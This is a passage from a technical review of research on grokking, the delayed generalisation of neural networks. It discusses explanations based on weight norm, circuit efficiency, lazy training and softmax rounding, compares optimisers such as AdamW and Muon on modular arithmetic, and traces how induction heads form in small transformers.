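Delayed generalisation doesn't require a neural network. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found this delay, known as grokking, in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which predict from an input's similarity to the training examples. They also induced it on algorithmic tasks by adding input dimensions with spurious information.

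### Large starting weights

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, blame the size of the weights. For each value of the weight norm, they looked for the direction of the weights with the lowest training loss, then plotted the training and test losses against the norm. The training loss is high for small norms and close to zero above some threshold. The test loss is U-shaped, with its minimum near a particular norm $w_c$. A network that starts at a larger norm $w_0$ finds a perfect fit nearby, and then only weight decay brings it down to $w_c$. With decay at rate $\gamma$, this takes

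$$t \approx \frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\gamma},$$

which has the same form as the delay in the three-weight model.

They first tested this on a small tanh network trained to imitate another network of the same shape. When its starting weights were twice the standard scale, the network failed to generalise without weight decay, generalised late with a little, and generalised sooner with more. At half the standard scale, it generalised quickly regardless of weight decay. They also delayed generalisation on MNIST, where there is normally no delay, by enlarging the starting weights and cutting the training set to 1,000 images.

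Liu and colleagues used the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had reverse-engineered, again with $p = 113$. The delay before generalisation was inversely proportional to the weight decay over roughly two orders of magnitude. At the usual settings, a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 1, AdamW shrinks the weights by 0.1 per cent per step, so decay alone would halve them in about 690 steps. When Liu and colleagues instead held the weight norm fixed at 0.8 times its usual starting value, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

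This is strong evidence that the norm matters, but the experiment both reduced the starting weights and prevented them from growing. In the ordinary run, the norm rises while the network memorises, then falls below its starting value as the network generalises, so the standard starting weights are not obviously too large.

Liu and colleagues argue that the best weight norm depends on the embeddings. The later layers have to classify on the order of $p^2$ cases with random embeddings, but only about $p$ with well-ordered ones. A norm that suits random embeddings is therefore too large for well-ordered ones. On this view, part of the delay is the time it takes to learn good embeddings. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal link between weight norm and delayed generalisation as unclear.

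### Why the smaller solution generalises

The argument still needs a reason why a small-norm solution to this task should also generalise. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) offers one by comparing two kinds of circuit, meaning internal mechanisms that turn inputs into answer scores. One kind memorises the training pairs and the other computes the sum. A circuit is more efficient if it produces equally large scores with smaller weights.

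Even after the network has fitted every pair, larger scores lower the cross-entropy loss by making its answers more confident. Weight decay penalises the weights that produce those scores. The two effects balance at a point where the more efficient circuit produces most of the scores.

Memorising requires a larger weight norm with every added pair, while computing the sum does not. If memorising took one weight of size 1 per pair, for instance, $D$ pairs would need a norm of $\sqrt{D}$, and a circuit that computes the sum with a norm of 50 would have the smaller norm above 2,500 pairs. Varma and colleagues therefore expect a critical dataset size, below which weight decay favours memorising. This size should not depend on the strength of the weight decay, as long as there is some.

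They simulated the competition with two lookup tables, each multiplied by a learned strength. As in a two-layer linear network, the strength was a product of two weights, so a table that started with small weights grew slowly. When the general table was more efficient but slower to grow, the simulation reproduced grokking. When it was less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both grew at the same speed, there was no delay. Efficiency thus decides whether the network generalises, and the difference in speed decides whether it does so late. (The simulation assumes both properties, so it can't show that real networks have them.)

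The more convincing evidence comes from two new predictions. Varma and colleagues took a network that had already generalised and continued training it on fewer pairs than the critical size. It went back to memorising and its test accuracy collapsed, which they called "ungrokking". When they trained on a number of pairs near the critical size, test accuracy rose late and only partially, reaching 83 per cent in one run.

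Ungrokking helps to separate the explanations. The network begins the second stage with small weights and good features, so neither large initial weights nor an initial lazy phase can explain why it then generalises less well. A change in which circuit fits the training data with smaller weights can explain it, but this theory does not explain why the general circuit is slower to learn.

### From lazy to rich training

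In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose that generalisation comes late because the network first fits its training data with its initial features, and only later learns features suited to the task. They expect a delay when the initial features match the task badly, the network starts in the lazy regime, and there is enough data to generalise eventually, but not so much that training and test loss fall together.

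The usual test is to make training lazier or richer and measure the delay in generalisation. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) reports that changes which take a network out of the lazy regime, such as smaller starting weights, larger targets or a smaller output multiplier, also removed the delay in various settings. It therefore treats grokking as a case of poor initialisation.

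*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) proves that such a switch occurs in several settings with large starting weights and small weight decay. Early training leads to an overfitted lazy solution, which a different bias later corrects. In Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's summary, the switch to a maximum-margin solution comes after a time of order $\lambda^{-1}\log\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the scale of the starting weights. The three-weight model has the same delay. The late bias can also come from margin maximisation without weight decay, which is compatible with the 2022 division run, though the transition may then be less sharp.

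These results fit well with Omnigrok, since large starting weights are one way to make a network lazy. They also complement the efficiency argument, which concerns the solution that training ends with.

Singh and colleagues dispute the lazy phase for transformers trained with AdamW because of how experimenters adjust the learning rate for the output multiplier, also written $\alpha$ here. Under gradient descent with squared error, the gradient grows roughly as $\alpha^2$, so experimenters divide the learning rate by $\alpha^2$ to keep the steps comparable. Adam already cancels a constant factor in the gradient, so the division only shortens the steps. It also weakens weight decay, because PyTorch multiplies the decay by the learning rate. At $\alpha = 2$, the step size and the decay both fall to a quarter, which would lengthen the delay even without laziness.

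When Singh and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, the trend reversed, and networks with larger multipliers generalised sooner. They also found that the internal signals just before the output layer changed substantially throughout training, which is inconsistent with lazy training.

Experiments that vary the multiplier under AdamW are therefore poor evidence for a lazy phase. This objection doesn't apply to the proofs, or to experiments with gradient descent and squared error. It also doesn't rule out slow feature learning as the cause of the delay, because features can change from the first step without yet being useful for unseen pairs.

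### When weight decay is absent

Without weight decay, a network trained on a small fraction of the pairs often never generalises. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traced this to rounding errors in the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total.

Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps 24 significant binary digits, so adding a number smaller than $2^{-23}$ to 1 leaves exactly 1. Once the right answer's score exceeds every other score by more than about 16, the other answers no longer change the computed softmax sum. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and so is the gradient for the right answer. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. With 64-bit arithmetic, the gap must be about 36.

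Leads grow this large because a network that has fitted its data can always lower the loss by scaling up all its scores by the same factor, which changes none of its answers. After the network reached perfect training accuracy, the gradient pointed largely in the direction of this scaling.

Prieto and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, without weight decay, and recorded how many training pairs had collapsed. With intermediate amounts of data, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped rising when collapse began. In 64-bit arithmetic, it stopped rising later. Deliberately setting the gradients for the right answers to zero stopped generalisation in much the same way.

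They then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly, and called the result StableMax. When trained on 40 per cent of the pairs, the network stayed at chance on unseen pairs with the ordinary softmax, but grokked with StableMax without any regularisation. Another method, $\perp$Grad, keeps the ordinary loss but removes the part of each gradient that only scales up the scores. With this change to AdamW, the network generalised quickly without first overfitting.

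The StableMax networks generalised while their weight norm rose substantially, so the norm doesn't have to fall for a network to generalise. This conflicts with the idea that a network has to shrink into a narrow range of norms, but not with the efficiency argument, which concerns the size of the scores relative to the weights.

StableMax also changes the loss, though, making it fall as a power of the scores instead of exponentially, and this could affect which solution the network learns. Higher precision is a cleaner test because it leaves the loss unchanged, but it only postponed the collapse, and it was not enough when the network trained on 40 per cent of the pairs. Softmax collapse is a good explanation of why learning stops without regularisation. In this account, the growth of the scores explains the delay, and $\perp$Grad is a more direct test of that.

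### What changes while the loss is flat

*Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) compares how fast deep linear networks fit the data with how fast they simplify. If the right answer's lead grows at a constant rate $\nu$, the cross-entropy shrinks like $e^{-\nu t}$, so each tenfold reduction takes the same additional time, $2.3/\nu$. Simplification follows a power law, so each tenfold improvement multiplies the total training time by a constant factor.

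Weight decay drives the slow process. The cheapest way to give a mode the strength $\sigma$ in a network of $L$ layers is to give it the weight $\sigma^{1/L}$ in each layer. The squares of these weights add up to $L\sigma^{2/L}$, so decay on the layers acts on the whole network like a penalty on

$$\sum_i \sigma_i^{2/L}.$$

With two layers, weight decay acts as a penalty on the nuclear norm of the product of the weight matrices. With three, a mode of strength 0.01 is penalised almost five times as much per unit of strength as a mode of strength 1, so decay tends to remove weak modes. Unlike gradient descent's own bias toward low rank, this bias acts late in training and does not depend on small starting weights. It suits modular addition because an output matrix built from a few waves has low rank.

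Both rates depend on assumptions about late training that Tan and colleagues do not derive from the starting weights. Weight decay keeps the weights bounded, so the lead can't grow steadily forever, and the fast rate can apply only for a limited period. The theorems also measure fitting and simplification on different scales, and they don't predict the length of the delay in steps. For nonlinear networks, the modular addition experiments support this explanation only qualitatively.

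Kumar and Sankaranarayanan examined the same period in nonlinear networks. With weight decay, the cross-entropy can level off above zero, since a network can classify every training pair correctly while giving the correct answers probabilities below 1. Before training 20 networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31, they chose to examine steps 4,500 to 12,000. During these steps, every network classified all its training pairs correctly, and its training loss varied by less than 8 per cent. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90 per cent.

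They also fitted a new output layer to the hidden features at various points in training, using only the training pairs. Its accuracy on unseen pairs passed 90 per cent more than 3,000 steps before the network's own accuracy did. The hidden features were therefore good enough for generalisation long before the network's output layer used them properly. Part of the delay comes from the output layer, so slow feature learning alone does not explain all of it.

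These networks used fixed-length updates, which in the hidden layer were similar to spectral descent, so their weights could keep moving however small the gradient was. They also started with a large first layer. In a one-block transformer trained in a similar way, the training loss rose while accuracy on unseen pairs approached 100 per cent. The zero-loss picture is therefore an approximation, since the weights may still be moving at a positive loss, with gradients that affect the network's features.

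### Optimiser, architecture and data

The optimiser's settings strongly affect the delay. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, trained four-layer transformers with AdamW on half the pairs for $p = 97$. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 cut the time to generalise from 1,090 passes over the data to 83. The time fell 13-fold for a 20-fold increase in weight decay, somewhat less than if the two were inversely proportional. Training failed at a decay of 10.

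Below a weight decay of about 0.016, few networks generalised in the time allowed. The threshold was about 0.051 for a multilayer perceptron and 0.037 for an LSTM, an older recurrent architecture. These thresholds partly reflect when the runs stopped, because networks with weaker decay take longer to generalise. In a longer experiment, 4 of 20 networks generalised but then lost that ability by 20,000 passes.

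Architecture can affect when a network generalises as much as weight decay does. Singh and colleagues varied the position of layer normalisation while keeping AdamW's settings fixed, and the networks that normalised the input to the ReLU layer generalised first. Normalising all the inputs to attention helped only slightly because it combined two opposing effects. Normalising only the inputs that determine what attention passes on made generalisation much faster, but networks that normalised only the inputs that determine the attention weights did not generalise within 10,000 steps.

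They suggest that the ReLU layer can memorise pairs by using the length of its input vector, and that normalisation prevents this. To test this, they recomputed the training loss with the length removed. The recomputed loss rose while an unnormalised network was memorising and fell as it generalised.

Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026), in *Grokking as Structural Inference*, attribute the delay to attention. In a simplified transformer, they prove that the gradient reaching the attention scores is at most a multiple of the square root of the training loss. If later layers memorise the data, the loss becomes small and attention stops learning which inputs matter. They also built networks whose weight norms matched those of successful ones but whose attention neglected an informative input. These networks failed to generalise, so a suitable norm is not enough in a transformer. But attention can't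 be the general cause of the delay, because multilayer perceptrons also grok and have no attention.

The delay also depends on how the numbers are encoded. Prieto and colleagues replaced the usual input, which has a separate entry for each number, with a random string of 14 binary digits per number. This made memorising harder, and training and test accuracy rose together without any regularisation. The delay therefore occurs when a network can memorise its training pairs much faster than it can learn the rule, and is not inherent to modular addition.

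The optimiser affects how long the network then takes to leave the memorised solution. $\perp$Grad is the clearest case, because it removes the delay by changing only the update. Most other differences between optimisers are harder to interpret, because the learning rate also sets the speed of weight decay. A comparison of two optimisers can easily measure a difference in decay instead of inductive bias.

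## Does the optimiser change the speed or the solution on modular addition?

An early answer, from *The Slingshot Mechanism* (Thilak, Littwin and colleagues, 2022), was that Adam generalises on these tasks because of an instability late in training. The experiments reused the division task of Power and colleagues, again with Adam and no weight decay.

The network went through repeated cycles after fitting the training pairs and before generalising. In each cycle, the output layer's weights grew rapidly while the features hardly changed. Then the training loss spiked, the features changed quickly, and those weights stopped growing for a while. Thilak and colleagues called each cycle a slingshot and found that accuracy on unseen pairs tended to jump when one occurred.

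Thilak and colleagues observed slingshots with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, a close relative of Adam, but not with SGD. When they raised $\epsilon$, the tiny constant in Adam's denominator, from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$, the slingshots disappeared and the network failed to generalise within 500,000 steps. They concluded that, without regularisation, grokking happens almost only at slingshots, and described this as a useful inductive bias of adaptive optimisers.

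### What causes the slingshots

*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traced the spikes to softmax collapse, the rounding error that Prieto and colleagues had found. This error removes the right answer's gradient but not those of the wrong answers, so the gradients no longer sum to zero. The imbalance pushes the output weights for all answers in a common direction. This enlarges the average feature, which strengthens the push.

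Eventually the right answer's lead shrinks for some examples and its gradient returns. By then Adam's running average of squared gradients has fallen almost to zero, so dividing by its square root produces a very large step. In the output layer, typical updates jumped from about $10^{-5}$ to $4 \times 10^{-4}$.

Using 64-bit arithmetic for the loss alone removed the spikes, as did subtracting the average from each example's gradients so that they summed to zero. Switching to plain gradient descent at zero loss, with a learning rate of 100,000, also produced a spike, but training never recovered. The spikes therefore come from a rounding error combined with very large steps, which Adam takes when gradients are tiny.

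In the division task, though, each spike still came with a rise in test accuracy. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, corrected the arithmetic and found that spikes can also do harm. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, removing the spikes made generalisation faster in all five seeds and raised average test accuracy from 94 to 100 per cent. On $a^2+b^2$ modulo 97, in a network without weight decay or layer normalisation, a spike cut test accuracy from 61 to 23 per cent, while the corrected run reached 85 per cent.

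Barron and colleagues argue that spikes appear helpful in networks that normalise the signals before the output layer and have no weight decay. Enlarging the weights before the normalisation leaves the scores unchanged but makes later steps smaller relative to the weights. Each spike enlarges these weights, and so acts as an accidental cut in the learning rate. On this account, the link between slingshots and generalisation holds in some setups but not for adaptive optimisers in general.

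The corrected arithmetic also revealed an effect of Adam on the solution itself. After the network has fitted a pair, the gradient shrinks like $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the right answer's lead over all the others combined. Adam's step is roughly $g/(|g|+\epsilon)$, which stays near full size until the gradient is about as small as $\epsilon$. Weight decay can then balance it, so the lead should settle near

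$$m \approx \ln(1/\epsilon).$$

For the default $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ this gives 18.4, and Barron and colleagues measured 17.9. For $10^{-12}$ it gives 27.6, and they measured 27.4. So $\epsilon$, which is meant to prevent division by zero, also determines how confident the finished network is.

### How much faster is Muon?

*Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold, 2025) compared Muon with AdamW on five arithmetic tasks modulo 97 and on the parity of 10-bit numbers, and also varied the softmax. Models trained with Muon took an average of 102.89 epochs (passes over the training data) to reach 95 per cent validation accuracy, while those trained with AdamW took 153.09.

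The difference is statistically clear, but the paper gives only this pooled average, so we cannot tell whether one or two tasks account for the gap. It also does not report the number of seeds or the learning rates. The addition and division runs trained on 80 per cent of the pairs, and with that much data there is usually little delay to shorten.

Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, tried to find out which part of Muon matters. Wang trained a one-layer transformer on 40 per cent of the pairs for addition modulo 97. The optimiser varied only for the hidden weight matrices, and every run used AdamW for the embeddings and the output layer.

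This version of Muon orthogonalises the momentum and also multiplies each step by a factor that depends on the matrix's shape. The factor doubles the step length for a matrix with four times as many outputs as inputs and leaves it unchanged for a square matrix. Wang switched the orthogonalisation and the scaling on and off separately. The table gives averages over five seeds at a learning rate of 0.001.

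| Update for the hidden matrices | Step at which accuracy first reaches 95% | Step after which it stays there | Largest singular value at first crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Muon | 1,856 | 1,856 | 5.5 |
| Orthogonalisation only | 1,744 | 1,744 | 6.2 |
| Shape factor only | 3,088 | 4,932 | 11.0 |
| AdamW | 2,372 | 4,488 | 15.9 |

Orthogonalisation alone was as fast as full Muon, so it appears to account for Muon's speed. The third row shows what is effectively SGD with momentum on the hidden matrices. Its results varied a lot between seeds, and at a learning rate of 0.0003 only one run in four generalised.

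Muon's lead over AdamW depends on the learning rate. In a separate sweep of three rates with four seeds each, Muon was ahead at 0.0003 and 0.001. Both optimisers were fastest at 0.003, where AdamW needed 838 steps to reach the threshold and Muon needed 881. Orthogonalisation without the shape factor needed 731. Full Muon therefore reaches the threshold no sooner than AdamW when each uses its best rate from the sweep.

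Muon's lead over AdamW also depends on the task. On subtraction, AdamW needed 5,850 steps and full Muon 8,925, and one of the five Muon runs never generalised. Wang attributes this to Muon's shape factor. Without that factor, Muon took 5,040 steps with a single Newton–Schulz round but 6,230 with the usual five, so only the single-round version was faster than AdamW, although Wang writes that the versions without the factor beat it. Subtracting $b$ is the same as adding $p-b$, so a ranking that reverses between two such similar tasks is not very robust.

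### Reaching the threshold and staying there

Both studies measured speed by when accuracy first reached 95 per cent, which favours an optimiser that gets there early and then falls back. Wang found such a case by reducing Muon's Newton–Schulz rounds from five to one and dropping the shape factor. Over eight seeds, this version first reached 95 per cent after 1,395 steps, compared with 1,750 for full Muon and 2,388 for AdamW. In six of the eight runs, accuracy later collapsed, to as low as 23 per cent. On average, this version stayed above the threshold only from step 3,800, while full Muon stayed there from step 1,750, so full Muon is the faster of the two when accuracy has to last.

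The stricter measure also has a weakness, because it depends on how long the experiment runs. A network that counts as stable in a short run might relapse in a longer one. Wang's figures are inconsistent. For Muon with a learning rate of 0.001, the main table gives step 1,856 as the point where accuracy became stable, but the learning-rate sweep gives step 4,744. Wang doesn't explain the difference.

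Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026), in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 for up to 100,000 steps. The Muon runs again used AdamW for the embeddings and output layer. All nine Muon settings generalised and later lost accuracy, although they used the five rounds that Wang found stable. Of the eleven AdamW settings, seven generalised and four of those later collapsed.

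In five of the Muon runs, the researchers located the failure by combining parts of the network from just before and just after the damaging update. The old output layer still worked with the new features, but the new output layer failed with the old ones. AdamW trained the output layer, so the damaging step was AdamW's. When the researchers corrected the rounding error in the loss from step 6,000 onwards, none of the five runs collapsed. The correction doesn't prevent every failure, since four networks with normalised signals failed through their embeddings even with accurate arithmetic from the start.

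Janati and colleagues also show how the choice of settings affects the speed comparison. Over five seeds, the median time to generalise was 5,400 steps for Muon and 8,300 for AdamW, a ratio of 1.54. But they chose the AdamW setting for both stability and speed. No Muon setting was stable, so they chose the Muon setting for speed alone. When they are compared by their fastest single runs, the ratio between the two optimisers was only 1.17.

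### Do the optimisers reach different solutions?

Wang argues that Muon and AdamW reach different solutions. When the networks first reached the threshold, the largest singular value was about a third as large with Muon as with AdamW. AdamW also concentrated the embeddings on relatively few frequencies, as in the networks that Nanda and colleagues analysed, while Muon left the frequencies almost equally strong. Wang's concentration score was 0.085 for AdamW and 0.022 for Muon. On the usual definition of this score, these values correspond to about 12 and 45 equally strong frequencies, out of 48 available.

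The gap in singular values is weak evidence for a different algorithm, because the update rules themselves tend to produce such a gap. At a learning rate of 0.001, an orthogonalised step can raise a matrix's largest singular value by only about 0.001, whereas an AdamW step on a 128-by-128 matrix can raise it by up to about 0.128 if all the entries move together.

Muon's embeddings might have a flat spectrum because they learned little, since random embeddings also have a nearly flat spectrum. Wang checked this by measuring how far the embeddings had moved, and found a distance of about 0.99 times their original length with every optimiser. But embeddings that had only shrunk to 1 per cent of their original length would give the same figure and keep their random spectrum. Measuring how much their direction had changed would be a better test.

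AdamW trained the embeddings in every run, so Muon could affect them only indirectly, through the gradients they received. Wang acknowledges that the Fourier measure is coarse and that the study covers one architecture at one scale. The study also has a single author, so independent tests matter.

Of the few studies on this question, the one by Janati and colleagues is the most direct. They measured the signals entering the output layer for every pair $(a, b)$ and split them into waves over the whole table of pairs. The signals were spread over the equivalent of 326 equally strong waves with Muon and 5 with AdamW. Waves that depend only on $a+b$ made up 28 per cent of the variation with Muon and 91 per cent with AdamW. The contrast recurred across seeds.

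Removing both the orthogonalisation and the normalisation from Muon reduced the count from 326 to 4, so these steps probably cause the spread. This evidence is less secure because the loss became infinite or undefined in all six of the modified runs that generalised. The result fits the theory of deep linear networks, in which spectral descent develops weak modes as fast as strong ones.

A broader spectrum does not necessarily mean a different algorithm. One test keeps only the part of the signals that depends on $a+b$ and checks whether the network still answers correctly. Networks trained with either optimiser passed perfectly, but the test cannot distinguish a network that adds from one that has memorised, because Janati and colleagues proved that a lookup table of the training pairs also passes. Keeping only that part averages the signals over all pairs with the same sum, so an unseen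 pair receives the stored answer of the training pairs that share its sum.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained networks with a form of spectral descent. After the networks had generalised, only about 12 per cent of the variation in their hidden units depended on $a+b$ alone. This also suggests that orthogonalised updates can produce a network that generalises with much of its activity outside the expected waves, but the study has no AdamW runs for comparison.

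There is reasonably good evidence that Muon spreads a network's signals over more waves than AdamW does, but it is unknown whether the two optimisers also lead to different ways of computing the sum. None of these studies trained a whole transformer with SGD, so they provide even less evidence about how SGD's solution differs from the other two.

### Optimisers built to shorten the delay

Some researchers have designed optimisers to make generalisation come sooner. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, treat each weight's gradient over training as a signal. They attribute overfitting to its fast changes and generalisation to its slow ones. Grokfast therefore averages past gradients to isolate the slow part and adds an amplified copy of it to the current gradient. They report that generalisation came more than 50 times sooner.

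Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, instead set all the singular values of the gradient to one, which is the same method as spectral descent. They motivate this with a linear model in which one input feature varies much less than the other. If that feature has variance 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.1, gradient descent reduces the error in its weight by 0.1 per cent per step, so halving the error takes about 690 steps. Rescaling the gradient to cancel the difference in variance cuts this to about seven steps.

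This calculation multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the input correlation matrix, whereas egalitarian gradient descent sets the gradient's singular values to one. The linear model has a single output, so its gradient has only one singular value, and setting that to one would change the length of the step but not its direction. The calculation explains why equal speeds might help, but it does not prove that egalitarian gradient descent achieves them.

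In experiments on modular addition with a two-layer ReLU network, the method generalised after a few epochs, while SGD went through a long plateau. A simpler version, which only rescales each column of the gradient to length one, was also much faster than SGD on addition, so exact equality between singular directions may be unnecessary. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob switch back to SGD once the validation loss shows that the network has generalised. This avoids the later period in which Janati and colleagues saw Muon runs collapse, but it requires held-out data to decide when to switch.

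*Second-Order Muon Done Right* (Che, 2026) introduces Go-MUON, which adds information about the data to Muon. Go-MUON measures the correlations among a layer's inputs and among the gradients at its outputs, uses them to rescale the momentum matrix, orthogonalises the result, and applies the same rescaling again. Che trained a three-layer transformer on half the pairs and required 99 per cent test accuracy at five evaluations in a row. For modulus 103, Go-MUON met this criterion at update 290 and Muon at update 2,320. For modulus 107, the figures were 220 and 4,520. Both optimisers fitted the training pairs after 64 to 68 updates.

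These ratios of 8 and 20 come from one seed per modulus. Muon's time almost doubled between two moduli of nearly the same size, so runs may vary widely. Che also tried only two learning rates for each optimiser. Muon did better at the lower of its two, 0.16, but Che did not test it at 0.08, the rate that worked best for Go-MUON. In the run with the 20-fold advantage, Go-MUON's accuracy later fell back below 99 per cent, and it was still dipping below that level at update 4,470, shortly before the point at which Muon first met the criterion.

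## In what order do small transformers learn?

In modular addition, the two numbers are always in the same two positions, but in ordinary text the most useful word for a prediction could be anywhere earlier, so a transformer has to learn where to look. Small transformers often learn this suddenly. Their loss stays on a plateau for a long time and then drops, much as it does when a deep linear network learns one mode after another. Spectral descent removes the plateaus in the linear network, and it might do the same in a transformer if the plateaus there have the same cause.

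### Attention and the induction head

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a vector for each one. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. The head computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with each earlier token's key, and a softmax converts these scores into weights that add up to one. The head's output is the weighted average of the values. Each layer runs several heads in parallel.

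An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a text begins "Ada Lovelace wrote to Babbage" and later reaches "Ada" again, an induction head raises the score of "Lovelace". This takes two heads in different layers. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it, so "Lovelace" carries the record "Ada". In the second layer, the induction head at the new "Ada" finds the token with that record, "Lovelace", and copies it to the output.

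The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. A standard one-layer transformer cannot follow it, because its key for "Lovelace" contains no information about the previous word.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for these heads in 34 language models at various points in training. They measured how much lower each model's loss was on the 500th token than on the 50th, which indicates how well the model uses earlier text. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this gap rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, then stayed there. At a gap of 0.4, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the training loss showed a visible bump. In one-layer models, the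 heads never formed and the gap stayed small.

Changes on individual tokens fit this explanation. During the jump, a model became much better at completing a repeated "Dursleys" in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. It also became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs", which would mislead an induction head in the same way.

Olsson and colleagues also had experimental evidence for small models. They changed the architecture so that each key included part of the previous token's key, which gives a single layer information that normally requires two layers. With this change, one-layer models developed the ability to use earlier text, and deeper models developed it sooner. In another test, they removed heads from trained models and found that almost all of the benefit from earlier text in small attention-only models came from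 induction heads.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives weaker evidence for its larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. It does not test the effect of removing heads from these models, and it uses only 15 snapshots of each training run, so two changes could easily seem to coincide. The paper also suggests another explanation, that the jump in in-context learning is the point at which a model learns to combine its layers in general. Induction heads would then be one of several mechanisms that appear together. The paper describes the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as correlational.

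### From single tokens to pairs

Natural text is too varied for anyone to say exactly what a model knows before the jump. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) instead used Markov chains, random sequences in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. Each 100-symbol training sequence came from a new chain with randomly chosen probabilities, so the network had to estimate them from the sequence itself.

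The simplest strategy for predicting the next symbol in the sequence AAABBBBBBA gives A and B equal odds. A better one counts single symbols and gives B a probability of 60 per cent, since six of the ten symbols are B. The best strategy counts pairs, by finding every earlier copy of the current symbol and tallying what came next. Here the current symbol is A, and earlier As were followed twice by A and once by B. For these chains, the right estimate adds one to each count, which gives A a probability of 3/5, or 60 per cent. Counting pairs is a statistical version of what an induction head does.

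Edelman and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer and compared its predictions with those of each strategy throughout training. The network first gave every symbol equal odds and soon matched the single-symbol strategy. It stayed close to that strategy for a long time, then switched quickly to counting pairs. Ten runs with different seeds went through the same stages, although the time of the switch varied. A one-layer transformer did no better than the single-symbol strategy, even with eight times as much training. When each symbol depended on the previous two, a transformer with three heads per layer learned to count single symbols, then pairs, then triples.

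This looks like the simplicity bias of a deep linear network, except that in the transformer the simple strategy seems to delay the better one. In the linear network with aligned weights, each mode grows independently, so removing the strong mode would not speed up the weak one. Edelman and colleagues also trained on chains in which both symbols were about equally common, so single-symbol counts carried almost no information. The network then learned to count pairs much sooner and without a long plateau, even when they tested it on the original chains.

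The altered chains also differ from the original two-symbol chains in how strongly each symbol depends on the one before it. The probability of an A after an A differs from the probability of an A after a B by 1/3 on average in the original chains and by about 1/2 in the altered ones. This stronger signal from pairs may account for some of the gain in speed.

### Why the first layer has to wait

Edelman and colleagues analysed a simplified model to find the cause of the stages. It has two sets of weights: one determines how far back the first layer looks, and the other determines which symbols the second layer matches. From uniform starting weights, the first step of gradient descent correctly moves the second layer towards matching each symbol with itself. But it moves the first layer towards looking at the current symbol, when it should look at the one before. The weight for looking back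 one position becomes the largest only at the second step, when the matching is partly right. The first layer therefore gets a useful gradient only once the second layer has begun to learn.

The analysis also made the unexpected prediction that, on the way to the solution, the first layer should develop a preference for looking back any odd number of positions, although only looking back by one helps. Edelman and colleagues found the same pattern in the full transformer shortly before its second drop in loss. A match on such an unusual detail is good evidence that the simplified model captures part of what happens in the transformer. The simplified model matches the plateau less well, since it spent little or no time using single-symbol counts.

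The study used SGD to train the simplified model but AdamW to train the two-layer transformers, so plain gradient descent is not necessary for long plateaus to occur. Sign descent avoids the plateaus of the simplest linear networks, where the gradient is small but points the right way. Rescaling the gradient helps much less if it initially points the wrong way, as it does for the first layer here. Even with an optimiser that escapes saddle points quickly, one layer may therefore have to learn before another can. Testing this would require training the same transformer on the same chains with several optimisers, which the study did not do.

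*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that Edelman and colleagues assume unlimited data. Their network had no fixed set of sequences to memorise. With a limited set, memorising could compete with counting pairs, as it competes with the general rule in modular addition.

### Three parts that work only together

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied a task in which copying gives the exact answer. Each sequence shows two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then shows one of the characters again, and the network has to give that character's label. The labels change at random from one sequence to the next, so the network can find the answer only in the current sequence.

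With five possible labels, random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The network first learned to pick one of the two labels it had just been shown, which raised its accuracy to 50 per cent. Accuracy stayed there for a while, then jumped to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed. The network was also almost always right on characters and label pairs that were not in its training data.

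Reddy (2023) had already looked for what was missing during such plateaus by tracking internal signals in a three-layer network whose induction heads also formed suddenly. Singh and colleagues point out that tracking signals gives only correlations, so they held chosen signals at fixed values throughout training and watched how the rest of the network learned.

They identified three components that develop smoothly and whose interaction may produce the sudden jump. After the head finds the label, one component copies it to the output. Earlier work had mostly treated this copying as easy and focused on how the head finds the right token.

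Smooth progress can look sudden when a network's performance depends on the product of several components. If three components improve steadily together, their product is 0.8 per cent when each is 20 per cent complete, 12.5 per cent when each is at 50 per cent, and 73 per cent when each is at 90 per cent, so most of the improvement comes late.

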